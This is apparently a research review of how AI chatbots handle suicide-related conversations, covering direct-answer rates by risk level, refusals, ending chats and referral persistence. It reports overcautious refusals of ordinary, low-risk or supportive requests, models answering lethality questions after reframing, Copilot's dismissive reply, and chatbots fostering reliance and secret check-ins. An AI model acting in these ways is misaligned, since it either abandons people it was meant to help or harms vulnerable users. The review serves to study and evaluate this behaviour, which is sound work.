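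In October 2024, the researchers asked each of three models every question 100 times. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* identifies the models as ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two researchers coded the 9,000 replies, according to Petrova's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (2025). They counted a reply as direct if it gave specific information related to the question, and as non-direct if it refused, deflected or generalised.

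The models mostly did well at the extremes. None of them ever directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Gemini directly answered only 25% of the very-low-risk questions and, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries*, wouldn't say which state has the highest suicide rate.

The models hardly distinguished between low-, medium- and high-risk questions. ChatGPT answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. Claude answered 69% of the high-risk questions and Gemini 20%. Elbarbary and colleagues report that the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ significantly from the odds for very-low-risk ones. ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions comparing the lethality of methods, but ChatGPT frequently declined to list online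 resources for people with suicidal thoughts.

The ratings came from a small convenience sample of clinicians, and another panel might have sorted the questions differently. Petrova also notes that a model may have refused in response to a keyword rather than the question's meaning. More importantly, the ratings concern the misuse of an answer, not how much danger the user is in. The clinicians rated a request for advice from someone having suicidal thoughts as medium risk, so a company that blocked every question rated medium or higher would refuse to answer that person.

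### The same questions in 2026

Cantor and colleagues, including McBain, repeated the test in March 2026 with five newer models and 30,000 replies. They sent each question through the developer's consumer app and through its API, which other firms use to build products on the model. Another language model sorted the replies, and its labels matched those of human coders for 96.3% of a sample of 300.

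The table gives the average percentage of direct replies at each risk level. The first figure is for the app and the second is for the API.

| Risk level | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 / 0 | 0 / 48 | 14 / 16 | 3 / 43 | 0 / 17 |
| High | 41 / 61 | 61 / 95 | 85 / 65 | 18 / 99 | 38 / 80 |
| Medium | 74 / 79 | 86 / 96 | 89 / 81 | 48 / 80 | 58 / 100 |
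| Low | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 91 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Very low | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 99 / 100 |

Over-blocking of low-risk questions has nearly disappeared. The 2024 test also used the companies' APIs, so the API figures are the fairer comparison. They show that ChatGPT went from answering 73% of low-risk questions to all of them, and Gemini from 25% of very-low-risk questions to all of them. The models also distinguish better between risk levels, and in every app the share of direct answers falls as the risk rises from low to very high.

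However, some models have become less careful with the most dangerous questions. In 2024, none of the three directly answered a very-high-risk question, but in the later test Claude answered 48% of them through the API and Gemini 16%. All of these answers were to technical questions about lethality. Through the API, no model answered the three questions that asked outright how to make an attempt succeed. The models may be responding more to whether a question makes its purpose obvious than to how someone could use the answer.

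In Claude's own app, the company's additional safeguards reduced the 48% to zero. Other firms that use the model don't automatically get those safeguards. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts to a video game character, which the game's developer never planned for. They ran the API tests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and they expect most real products to fall between zero and 48%.

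The apps still differ in how they handle some ordinary questions. Claude and Gemini always answered when asked which suicide method is most common in the United States, a published statistic. ChatGPT answered 75% of the time, Llama 11% and Grok 2%. Grok's app also never directly answered the person having suicidal thoughts who asked for advice, though the same model always did through the API. Cantor and colleagues consider it clinically appropriate to answer that request for advice directly and give crisis resources.

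### Why a direct answer isn't always a bad one

The share of direct answers is only a rough measure of safety. One high-risk question, which didn't ask about methods, came from someone who felt they had exhausted every option and asked whether suicide can be justified. Claude's app gave a direct answer 3% of the time and Gemini's 52%, but the coding doesn't show what the other replies were like. Some may have been kind and lengthy without settling the question, and others may have been just one sentence and a phone number. This difference matters far more to the person asking than whether the answer was direct.

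A reply can count as non-direct and still be one that nobody would want a suicidal person to receive. In one example that Cantor and colleagues reproduce, a chatbot that was asked about suicide methods cheerfully reported that its search had found nothing and offered to help rephrase the question.

Adding a crisis line doesn't make dangerous information safe either, because the user can ignore the referral. In the 2026 test, 67.5% of the direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions also contained a referral. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports the same pattern in Transluce's simulated conversations, where a model might urge the user to seek support and still supply the harmful material they asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which more often supplied the material without expressing concern.

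### What the refusals left out

*The Goldilocks Zone* (Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues, 2025) found that only six of 150 chatbot replies to suicide-related queries (4%) contained evidence-based prevention content. Zuromski and colleagues cite this finding and suggest that chatbots may have overcorrected toward caution.

Between February and May 2024, Van Meter and colleagues entered ten queries three times each into ChatGPT 3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Some queries were popular searches about suicide, and others were searches that patients had made before going into hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Two clinical psychologists coded the replies. To count as evidence-based, a reply had to include something from a tested suicide intervention, such as advice on making a safety plan.

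Most replies (79%) were supportive in tone, but only 24% gave a crisis line number and 11% asked a follow-up question. Of the 36 replies that gave a number, 29 came from Gemini and none came from ChatGPT or GPT-4. Harmful content was rare (5%) and came only from Copilot, mostly in the links it added.

The 4% isn't an estimate of how chatbots treat someone who confides in them, because six of the ten queries asked about methods and many were fragments like those people type into a search engine. The figure is also far too old to describe current models. But Van Meter and colleagues ran a comparison that is still worth repeating with each new model. They told ChatGPT they were feeling depressed and asked how to think more positively, and it gave a detailed, evidence-based plan. When they changed "depressed" to "suicidal", it said it wasn't equipped to help and told them to talk to someone else.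 When they asked about the best interventions for a suicidal person, it again gave a full and useful answer.

The model could provide the information but didn't give it to the person who most needed it. Van Meter and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, which fits the pattern, though their study can't establish a motive. Such a refusal does nothing to restrict method information, since the user hadn't asked for any.

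### What the public and users want

The public appears to support blocking method information, although DOAR's survey of potential jurors reported support for this and other safeguards as a single figure. No poll appears to have included a separate question about it. Clinicians' views are clearer at the extremes. The RAND panel judged the most explicit requests very dangerous to answer and statistical questions hardly dangerous.

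Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which many chatbots refused to discuss a basic question about what suicide is. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, reports that some users felt abandoned or disoriented when a model abruptly ended a high-risk conversation without explanation. In the Varadarajan survey, most users who had received generic replies disapproved of them. None of these findings shows users demanding method information. A chatbot could therefore withhold it, as the public apparently wants, without giving users the kind of reply they resent.

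### Withholding one thing and staying with the person

Suppose someone who has said they want to die asks which method is most lethal. A chatbot could reply:

> I won't help with ways of dying, but I do want to keep talking about what's going on. Are you thinking of acting on this tonight? If there's something nearby you've thought of using, could you put it out of reach or ask someone to keep it for you? You can also call or text 988 at any hour.

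The reply withholds only method information and says so openly, which is more honest than pretending that a search found nothing. The rest of the reply draws on direct questioning and safety planning. No trial has tested this combination in a chatbot, but it doesn't withhold anything that could help the person.

A student or nurse who asks the same question without any sign of distress may have a legitimate reason. The chatbot can explain why restricting access to lethal methods is an effective way to prevent suicide without ranking the methods, and this is often enough for coursework. Some researchers will need more detail, which they can usually find in the scientific literature. If a user asks about suicide rates, warning signs or treatment, the chatbot should answer plainly instead of showing only a crisis banner, and perhaps add that the user can also talk about how they are doing.

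Requests are harder to judge when the risk depends on what the user said earlier. Zuromski and colleagues describe tests in which a user mentioned a serious loss and then asked for a fact that would be harmless by itself but could help someone attempt suicide. Chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time. In another study, researchers first said they were at high risk and then reframed their requests. Many models disregarded the first statement, and most gave enough information to answer the original question in fewer than two further turns. A chatbot should take an earlier disclosure into account until it has good reason to think the danger has passed, and a new explanation for the same request isn't a good enough reason.

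Chatbots should also consider that a user who asks about a suicidal friend may be asking about themselves. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, by Campbell, Babb and colleagues, used test questions about a suicidal friend because adolescents often ask about their own troubles that way. Replies were fuller and more accurate in the summer of 2024 than in the spring of 2023, and by 2026 all five models that Cantor and colleagues tested answered such a question every time. A good answer works whether or not the friend exists. It explains how to ask the friend about suicide, how to stay in touch and where to get help, and then asks how the user is coping.

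## Refusing to talk or ending the conversation

A chatbot that withholds method information can still talk about everything else. When it disengages, it withdraws from the person too. Disengagement takes four forms:

- Flat refusal: the chatbot says it can't help and leaves it there.
- Change of subject: it passes over what the user said, or offers to talk about something else.
- Referral with no further talk: it gives a crisis line and responds to nothing else in the message.
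- Ended chat: the app accepts no more messages in that conversation.

Only ending the chat prevents the user from writing more, but any of the four responses can leave a suicidal person thinking the subject is closed.

Frequent refusals don't make a chatbot safe. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, found that Meta AI often replied "Sorry, I can't help" to teenagers looking for healthy support. It also joined in planning dangerous activities when testers prompted it to.

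### Company rules on disengagement

According to TIME, OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines had ChatGPT refuse conversations about self-harm with a reply such as "I can't answer that". OpenAI reversed this rule before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024. Under the amended guidelines, the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" and must not encourage self-harm. The practice may have changed before the written rule did, since training in supportive, empathic replies began in early 2023, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.

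The reversal is now part of a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that the company relaxed its safeguards to "prioritize engagement". OpenAI says its goal isn't to hold people's attention. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the family wants several changes, including that ChatGPT automatically end any conversation that turns to methods of suicide or self-harm.

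Anthropic has published the clearest rule on ending chats. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that these models could close a conversation in the company's consumer apps if a user persisted with abuse or harmful requests despite several attempts at redirection. Claude can also close a chat if the user asks it to. The company built the feature mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, and it directs Claude not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Claude could still end a chat with a suicidal user, because it has to recognise the risk, which is hard if an abusive user is also desperate, and "imminent" may not cover someone with passive suicidal ideation.

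Meta appears to have moved away from referring teenagers elsewhere without further conversation. BBC's *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens about suicide* described Meta's 2025 plan to direct teenagers to expert resources instead of discussing suicide with them. By July 2026, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* said that the right response acknowledges teenagers' feelings while helping them get support offline, and that Meta was using feedback from more than 75 clinicians to improve its chatbot's replies. But a chatbot can acknowledge a feeling in one sentence, so this doesn't settle how long it will keep talking.

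### What being refused is like

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of users' perspective. It draws on a survey of 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and on follow-up interviews with six of the users and ten of the professionals. The paper defines refusal as any failure to engage with a request in the way the user would expect from the context, which includes changing the subject.

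Participants read scenarios in which a chatbot refused someone and rated the effect on that person from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Professionals rated the refusals close to neutral, with an average of 4.07, and users rated them slightly harmful, with an average of 3.64.

The difference of 0.43 between users and professionals is weak evidence of a real disagreement. If each participant counts once, the standard error of the difference is larger, at about 0.5. The groups also judged different mixes of scenarios, because users saw ones that matched their own use of chatbots while professionals saw a random selection.

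Across both groups, participants rated the long-term effects of refusal higher (4.07) than the short-term effects (3.49). This is consistent with the idea that a refusal hurts at first and helps later. But participants were predicting how people in written scenarios would be affected, and nobody followed refused users for weeks to see what happened. The scenarios were drawn from 18 news stories and social media posts, which mostly described bad experiences. Three of the seven scenarios involved counselling or psychotherapy, and the rest involved companionship, coaching or relationship advice. Only 13 of the 32 users had ever been refused while seeking support.

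The interviews are more informative than the ratings. One woman recalled feeling shame the first time ChatGPT's safeguards stopped her, and said that she and many others experience such messages as "shaming and blaming us". A man who had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend was angry and sad when it wouldn't continue the conversation, and felt he was losing that friend. Another man felt betrayed when a chatbot refused to help him during an online quarrel, even though he knew it was a machine following safety rules. He later accepted the reasons for the refusal but still felt that nobody could help him.

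The professionals recognised the danger of refusing to talk. One thought that someone who already felt hopeless or depressed would probably conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. Another said that giving only a crisis number could feel like the AI hanging up. But many of the refusals in the interviews had nothing to do with suicide. One man had remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice.

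Softening a refusal doesn't necessarily help. The woman who felt shame preferred flat refusals to changes of subject, because she could at least tell what had happened. She thought the gentler responses hid stock phrases in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. This is only one person's opinion, but it gives designers reason to doubt that tactfully changing the subject is kinder.

The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek assistance, and he wished he had listened earlier. He came to see being shut down as a sign that he was getting too worked up, which made him feel better. He also considered himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. His account is good evidence that a redirection can be right even when it hurts. But he specifically praised the advice to seek help, which a chatbot can give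 without withdrawing.

Tang and colleagues divide a refusal into five phases, beginning before the chatbot has refused anything.

| Phase | What can go wrong | What participants suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Forming expectations | News stories and friends lead people to see the chatbot as a friend or an expert | Explain its limits early, as therapists explain when they must act on a suicide risk |
| Meeting the refusal | The chatbot takes a harmless or unclear message for a dangerous one | Ask what the user means, and grade the risk by plan, intent, means and past attempts |
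| Reading its wording | The user feels accused of doing something wrong | Attribute the limit to the system instead of the user |
| Receiving a referral | The advice is generic, obvious or impossible to follow | Offer local services and let the user choose, for instance between a call and a text line |
| Coping afterwards | The user gives up or tries another chatbot | Check in later and ask whether they contacted anyone |

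Tests that check only whether a model refused the right messages cover just the second row. One professional pointed to a further difference in the last row. Her clients are often upset when she reports a suicide risk, and some vow to tell her nothing more. She can usually try to rebuild the relationship afterwards, but a chatbot that has ended the conversation cannot.

### A model that invited less and less talk

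A user will notice a flat refusal, but it is harder to notice when a chatbot stays kind while no longer encouraging them to keep talking.

Nick Judd and colleagues asked 43 US therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients for *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. Each message disclosed one of seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, a depression diagnosis or an earlier suicide attempt. The researchers randomised the order of these disclosures for each client. After every reply, the participant recorded whether it named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to contact someone, gave a specific resource and invited more talk about the problem. All 829 replies came from one open model, OLMo-2-32b, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025.

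Only 14% of the replies invited the client to continue. The researchers estimate that, when a client disclosed past self-injury, the chance of an invitation was about 5% on the first turn and 0.8% on the seventh. The decline over the conversation was statistically significant. The odds that the model would name the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns, so a failure to notice the danger doesn't explain the decline. According to *New Sentio Research*, a summary from Sentio University, where most of the researchers work, the model "says something kind, and then closes the door". This overstates the finding somewhat, since the client could still write back and a reply can be welcoming without an explicit invitation.

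The disclosures may also not be the reason OLMo-2-32b invited less talk as the conversations went on. Every turn added exactly one risk factor, so the number of disclosures rose with the length of the conversation, and the model might invite less talk as any conversation gets longer. Seven-turn conversations without risk factors would have shown whether the disclosures mattered.

The messages were also mostly about the client's history, such as past suicidal thoughts, rather than a current wish to die. Judd and colleagues tested five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. They acknowledge that their ratings measure how well replies match clinical guidelines, not how replies affect users. Their results describe one older model. Most chatbots tested in September 2026 offered to keep talking, so the study is now more useful as a method for checking new models than as a description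 of them.

### Whether safety training is to blame

In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, BN and colleagues suggest that models pull back because developers train them to soothe people, mention crisis services and avoid disturbing content. They argue that these habits get in the way when helping someone requires continuing to talk about what disturbs them.

Prolonged exposure is a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the patient deliberately relives a traumatic memory until it becomes more bearable. In one study, four models played the therapist in 250 scenarios. Three of them often interrupted the patient with grounding exercises or reassurance, which in this treatment reinforces avoidance. Judges also flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services in the middle of an exercise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told a patient who was remembering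 a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

The researchers also tested an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy in which the therapist challenges an unhelpful thought and suggests a more balanced one. They added a sentence expressing distress, such as a mention of thoughts of self-harm, to 29 ordinary problems. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, completed 92% of the original exercises but 71% of the altered ones. Some of its replies stopped mid-sentence, and two were empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always completed the exercise, but judges found it added a safety check-in or similar material in 31% of the altered cases.

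Only the unfinished and empty replies amount to disengagement. BN and colleagues also count Sonnet's check-ins as a failure, partly because their instructions told the models to mention crisis resources only if danger was imminent. That makes sense when a therapist is running the session. But if someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about housework and mentions thoughts of hurting themselves, a check-in is the right response, even if it spoils the exercise.

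The evidence that safety training causes the unfinished replies is weak. The researchers didn't compare a model that had safety training with a version of the same model without it. Two of the four models performed almost perfectly with the added distress, although they had also had safety training. GPT-OSS-20B left 8% of exercises unfinished even without added distress. In the exposure scenarios, it gave 20 empty or nearly empty replies, 16 of them to messages classed as close to a crisis. About 14 would be expected by chance, because 70% of all the messages were in that class.

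The scoring is also open to doubt. All the judges were language models, and one gave replies an average of 0.90 for therapeutic appropriateness while another gave 0.52. The most alarming results, for patients at imminent risk, come from six messages, and the paper reports two different scores for Sonnet on those messages (0.72 and 0.33).

Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's distress, including many that then did the wrong thing. For anyone testing a chatbot, a warm first sentence is therefore poor evidence that the model has stayed engaged.

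### What follows a dismissive reaction

People's experiences of telling others about suicidal thoughts give some indication of what a refusal might do. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) found that 812 of 1,074 adults who had ever had such thoughts had told someone, while the other quarter had told nobody. If one of them tells a chatbot first, its reply will be the first response they get to disclosing these thoughts.

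The timing of disclosure makes a bad reaction risky. In *From emotion regulation to suicide-specific coping*, nine interviewees said they had disclosed suicidal thoughts to get attention for their situation and some relief, such as feeling seen or reassured. They tended to disclose when their self-control was slipping and they were still weighing whether to live or die, and they often felt ashamed and worried about being a burden. A refusal at that point could confirm their shame and deny them the relief they hoped for.

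Some people stop asking for help after a bad reaction. Participants in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* described being teased or disbelieved, or having someone tell others they were suicidal. They became reluctant to reach out again and more interested in managing alone, whereas those who had received support said it protected them. *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people* reports similar reluctance among people with depression and alcohol problems who had attempted suicide. One had collapsed in distress in front of three siblings, who laughed.

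The study that comes nearest to measuring behaviour is *How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses to the Disclosure*, which is based on interviews with 27 Australian women aged 18 to 24 who had self-harmed. Many had told an adult, who responded with silence, avoidance, anger or trivialisation. The researchers link such reactions to further self-harm.

All of these studies rely on memory, and someone who is still unwell may recall rejections more readily than kindness. None of the studies can show what would have happened after a better response. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to chatbots. A stock message from a chatbot probably hurts less than being laughed at by a sister, but someone who chose a chatbot because everyone had already let them down may have nobody else to turn to.

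The evidence that disengagement causes harm consists of reported distress and a plausible mechanism. No study appears to have measured whether people attempt suicide more often after a chatbot refuses to talk to them. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked more consistently than those that avoided the subject. This support is indirect, because the trials tested treatments rather than single replies. The evidence is enough to put the burden of proof on a company that wants its chatbot to withdraw, but it doesn't justify saying that refusals cause deaths.

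### The case for stopping

A company might meet that burden by arguing that the chatbot's next reply could do more harm than no reply. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's Copilot told a user who said they had post-traumatic stress that it didn't "care if you live or die", and gave another user mixed messages about suicide. Microsoft said that users had deliberately tried to fool the system. Models have improved much since then, but the argument doesn't depend on replies that bad being common. If 1% of replies were inappropriate and the errors were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Most such errors would be minor, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have found that their models behave worse as conversations get longer.

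A fixed message with a crisis line can't go wrong in this way. One of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed made essentially this argument, saying it is best to defer to human professionals because nobody knows how a user will interpret what the AI comes up with. The same person admitted that the user might take this as the AI giving up on them, but thought any other reply could be misread too.

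If a chatbot keeps talking, the user may also find it easier to hide suicidal thoughts from other people. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. If ChatGPT had refused to discuss the subject, she might have told one of them, or told nobody.

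Stopping helps only if the user then does something safer, and companies have little control over that. One of the users in the interviews moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after several refusals. When Claude ends a chat, the user can open a new one immediately. The new chat may restore safeguards that had weakened over a long conversation, but any warning signs from the old chat are lost unless the app carries them over, as ChatGPT's safety summaries do. The Raine family's proposal could also cut users off just as they get closer to acting, as could filters that block any mention of a method.

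The case for stopping is strongest when a model has already started to go wrong, for example by agreeing that the user's family would be better off without them, or when nobody has tested it in long conversations with suicidal users. Even then, the company only needs to stop the model from improvising. It could pass the conversation to a better-tested model or switch to wording that clinicians have approved. The woman who described the shame of being refused proposed a "listening mode", in which people could go on writing although the chatbot no longer answered in its usual voice. Another user wanted the chatbot to explain that it can make mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt anyone. A message based on both ideas might read:

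> I'm an AI and I can get things wrong, so from here on I'll keep my replies short and simple. You haven't done anything wrong, and you can keep writing. You can also call or text 988 at any hour to talk to a person.

Nobody has tested such a mode with suicidal users. The app would also have to keep checking each message for immediate danger, because if the user then said they were about to act, a short, simple reply without the emergency number would be indefensible.

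## When the user declines outside help and wants to keep talking

Even after a kind first reply with a working crisis line number, a suicidal user may say that they don't want to talk to anyone else but want to keep talking to the chatbot. The chatbot can recommend help again, or drop the subject and keep the person company. Researchers measure this difference as persistence, the number of times a chatbot recommends outside help after the user has declined it.

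### Why suicidal people often decline help

People with stronger suicidal thoughts tend to be less willing to seek help, a pattern psychologists call help negation. Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, surveyed 302 Australian university students. Those with more suicidal ideation were less inclined to turn to friends, family or professionals, and more inclined to turn to no one. Rastogi, Woolverton and colleagues, in *Suicidality associated with decreased help-seeking attitudes in college students*, studied 24,446 US undergraduates who all reported some suicidality. Those who had thought about or attempted suicide in the past year, or who thought a future attempt was likely, were less open to professional care. Students who had used mental health services before were more open to using them again.

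Both studies asked about intentions only once, so people who avoid help may also become more suicidal as a result. In either case, the chatbot users who most need a referral are among the most likely to decline it.

*Social comparison of mental health deliberate self injury and help negation* (2023) reports that hopelessness, stigma, shame, earlier experiences of help, and fears about treatment and confidentiality explain only part of the pattern. Not knowing what help is available is probably a minor cause. Participants in *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people* largely knew what was available and were still reluctant to use it, so giving them a crisis line number again would have told them nothing new.

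Distrust of professional care seems to be an important reason people decline help. *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts* (Mohn, Haga and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,251 Norwegian adults. Of these, 167 (5.1%) said they would seek neither help nor information if they had suicidal thoughts. The strongest predictor was low confidence in getting good professional care. Their confidence averaged 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for everyone else. They were also more likely to be men and less able to talk to friends or family. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, and the question was hypothetical for most of them, so 5.1% is probably far below the share of suicidal people who would decline help.

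Chatbot users may be even more reluctant to seek outside help. *A Preliminary Investigation of Going Online for Suicide-Related Reasons* compares 165 people who had used the internet for such reasons with 125 who had not. The first group had more suicidal ideation and felt less supported by their families. They were more likely to seek help online and less likely to seek it offline.

### What 17 chatbots did after the user said no

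Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) appear to have been the first to test this situation, in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In September 2026 they ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, 2,550 in total. Every conversation opened with one of 15 disclosures based on the Columbia scale, of which five expressed passive ideation, five active ideation and five some intention to act.

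The simulated user declined each referral, up to ten times, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." After the tenth refusal, or as soon as a reply contained no referral, the user asked to talk about something else and moved on to medieval history. A language model judged whether each reply contained a referral, using a broad definition that included a passing reminder that 988 exists and advice to stay near another person.

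All 17 chatbots did well at the start. Every one of the 2,550 conversations included a referral, 99.7% of them in the first reply, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific service. The first reply also asked about the user's safety in 72.6% of conversations. The chatbots would have looked similar if the test had ended after the first reply.

The chatbots responded differently as soon as the user declined help. Mean persistence ranged from 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which almost always kept referring the user to help through all ten refusals, to 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Eight chatbots stopped referring at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, but 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal. The companies' flagship models were at both ends of the range.

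The table shows five of the chatbots, from most to least persistent. The figures are percentages of replies, except in rows that refer to conversations.

| Behaviour | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | ChatGPT default | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a referral even after the tenth no | 99.3 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Urged outside help | 99.9 | 94.5 | 43.1 | 19.2 | 2.6 |
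| Asked what stood in the way | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Asked about safety | 2.0 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Advised putting means out of reach | 3.8 | 97.3 | 66.1 | 1.6 | 28.9 |
| Acknowledged its own limits | 90.2 | 40.4 | 19.8 | 24.2 | 1.3 |
| Offered to continue | 0.7 | 94.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject | 99.3 | 89.3 | 34.0 | 1.3 | 76.0 |
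| Asked about safety after the change of subject | 0.7 | 90.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 22.7 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeated its referral to outside help, wording it differently each time. It rarely asked whether the user was safe or offered to keep talking. This is close to the kind of disengagement in which a chatbot gives a crisis line and responds to nothing else.

Claude Opus 5.5 always asked about safety and offered to continue the conversation, but it rarely urged outside help or mentioned its own limits. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, gave crisis numbers to a user who thought they might want to kill themselves. When the user declined, it answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about safety in the same reply but made no further referral.

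That reply might be defensible for someone with passive ideation, but few clinicians would accept it from a colleague talking to someone who intends to act. Opus 5.5 barely distinguished between levels of danger. Its mean of 0.01 over 150 conversations amounts to one or two sustained referrals in total, so in at least 48 of the 50 conversations that began with an intention to act, the judging model found no referral in Opus 5.5's reply to the user's first refusal.

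The persistence score is a little unfair to Opus 5.5, though. The script changed the subject at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that had stopped making referrals scored the same as one that would resume them a few turns later. After the subject changed, Opus 5.5 referred the user again in 76% of conversations, compared with 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Among the 17 chatbots, those that were less persistent in encouraging outside help tended to present themselves more often as the user's source of support. The rank correlation was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Gatekeepers learn to keep encouraging outside help rather than present themselves as the source of support, since their aim is to connect the person to help. A suicidal user who says the chatbot is the only one they can talk to may take a warm "I'm here" as agreement.

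This correlation is less certain than the counts of referrals because it depends on a model's labels for tone. Those labels matched a human coder's on 84% of replies, the lowest agreement among the ten items that Nepal and colleagues analysed. When four models labelled the same 200 replies, the share labelled as presenting the chatbot as the user's support ranged from 14.5% to 35.0%, depending on the model.

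### Barriers, severity and newer versions

Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. The replies were slightly better than this figure suggests, because it excludes those that guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, for instance by mentioning that a service is free and confidential. The simulated user also volunteered a few reasons, such as that nobody would understand. Still, a chatbot that recommends a crisis line ten times without asking why the person won't use one has missed the most useful question it could ask. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, asked most often, in 12.2% of its replies, but it never kept up its referrals through all ten messages.

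Severity made only a modest difference to persistence. Chatbots continued through an average of 4.27 declined referrals after a disclosure of intent, compared with 3.01 after passive ideation. Severity made more difference to whether they raised the referral again after the change of subject. They did so in 68.4% of conversations that began with intent and 40.0% of those that began with passive ideation. Nepal and colleagues put the odds ratio at 10.07 after adjusting for differences between chatbots, but as the two percentages show, this doesn't mean that a new referral was ten times as likely. Overall, persistence depended far more on the chatbot than on the severity of the disclosure.

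The study included five pairs of consecutive versions, and in every pair the newer one persisted less. Only the two OpenAI lines fell substantially, by about half. Gemini Flash went from 9.94 to 9.33, partly because the newer version sometimes returned an empty reply, and both Claude lines were already near zero. These results are a good reason to retest every release, but weaker evidence of an industry-wide trend.

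Nepal and colleagues tested the models through an API with no system prompt, so people who use the companies' own apps may see something different. In Gemini's app the crisis panel stays on the screen, and in Claude's app a banner may still show a helpline after the model has stopped mentioning one. The simulated user also sent the same lines whatever the chatbot wrote, whereas a real person would react to its replies. Because no real person took part, the audit can't show whether any level of persistence gets more people to accept help, and Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be.

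### Company, reliance and long conversations

Chatbots have good reasons to let the user keep talking. A user who is writing remains in contact, and each message gives the chatbot another chance to ask about danger or suggest somebody to call. Many users chose a chatbot because they didn't want to burden anyone, so pressing them to phone a friend straight away means asking them to do what they were avoiding.

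People who have needed help also tend to defend the right to decline it. *Development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour* describes an earlier version of the Delphi guidelines that Ross, Kelly and Jorm later revised. One proposed rule required a first aider who knew that someone was suicidal to call a doctor or other professional. All of the carers and 72% of the professionals endorsed it, compared with only 13% of the consumers, the panel that represented people who receive such help. The rule went further than repeating a phone number, so the vote doesn't measure support for repeatedly suggesting help, but it shows that the groups may view a user's refusal very differently.

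Suicidal users face greater risks than other users. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants with suicidal ideation scored about half a standard deviation higher than the rest on reliance and on exposure to replies that facilitate harm. Exposure to such replies had no detectable link with how often people used chatbots for support, which suggests that limiting usage wouldn't by itself protect them.

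OpenAI and Anthropic have both found that their models behave worse in long conversations. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied how this can happen in mental health conversations. They had a language model play 50 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with three chatbots (DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3). Another instance of that model stopped the conversation as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary, for example by promising that everything would be fine, taking on the role of a therapist or describing itself as the patient's main support.

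The chatbots crossed a boundary in almost nine out of ten conversations. In about half of the violations they promised certainty, in a fifth they took on a professional role, and in an eighth they used language of dependence or exclusivity. They rarely approved of self-harm. One simulated patient, a newly sober father who distrusted the health system, wanted the chatbot to act as his private sponsor. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed to nightly, confidential check-ins, "just between you and me". A promise like that gives someone who has already declined outside help a reason to keep declining it.

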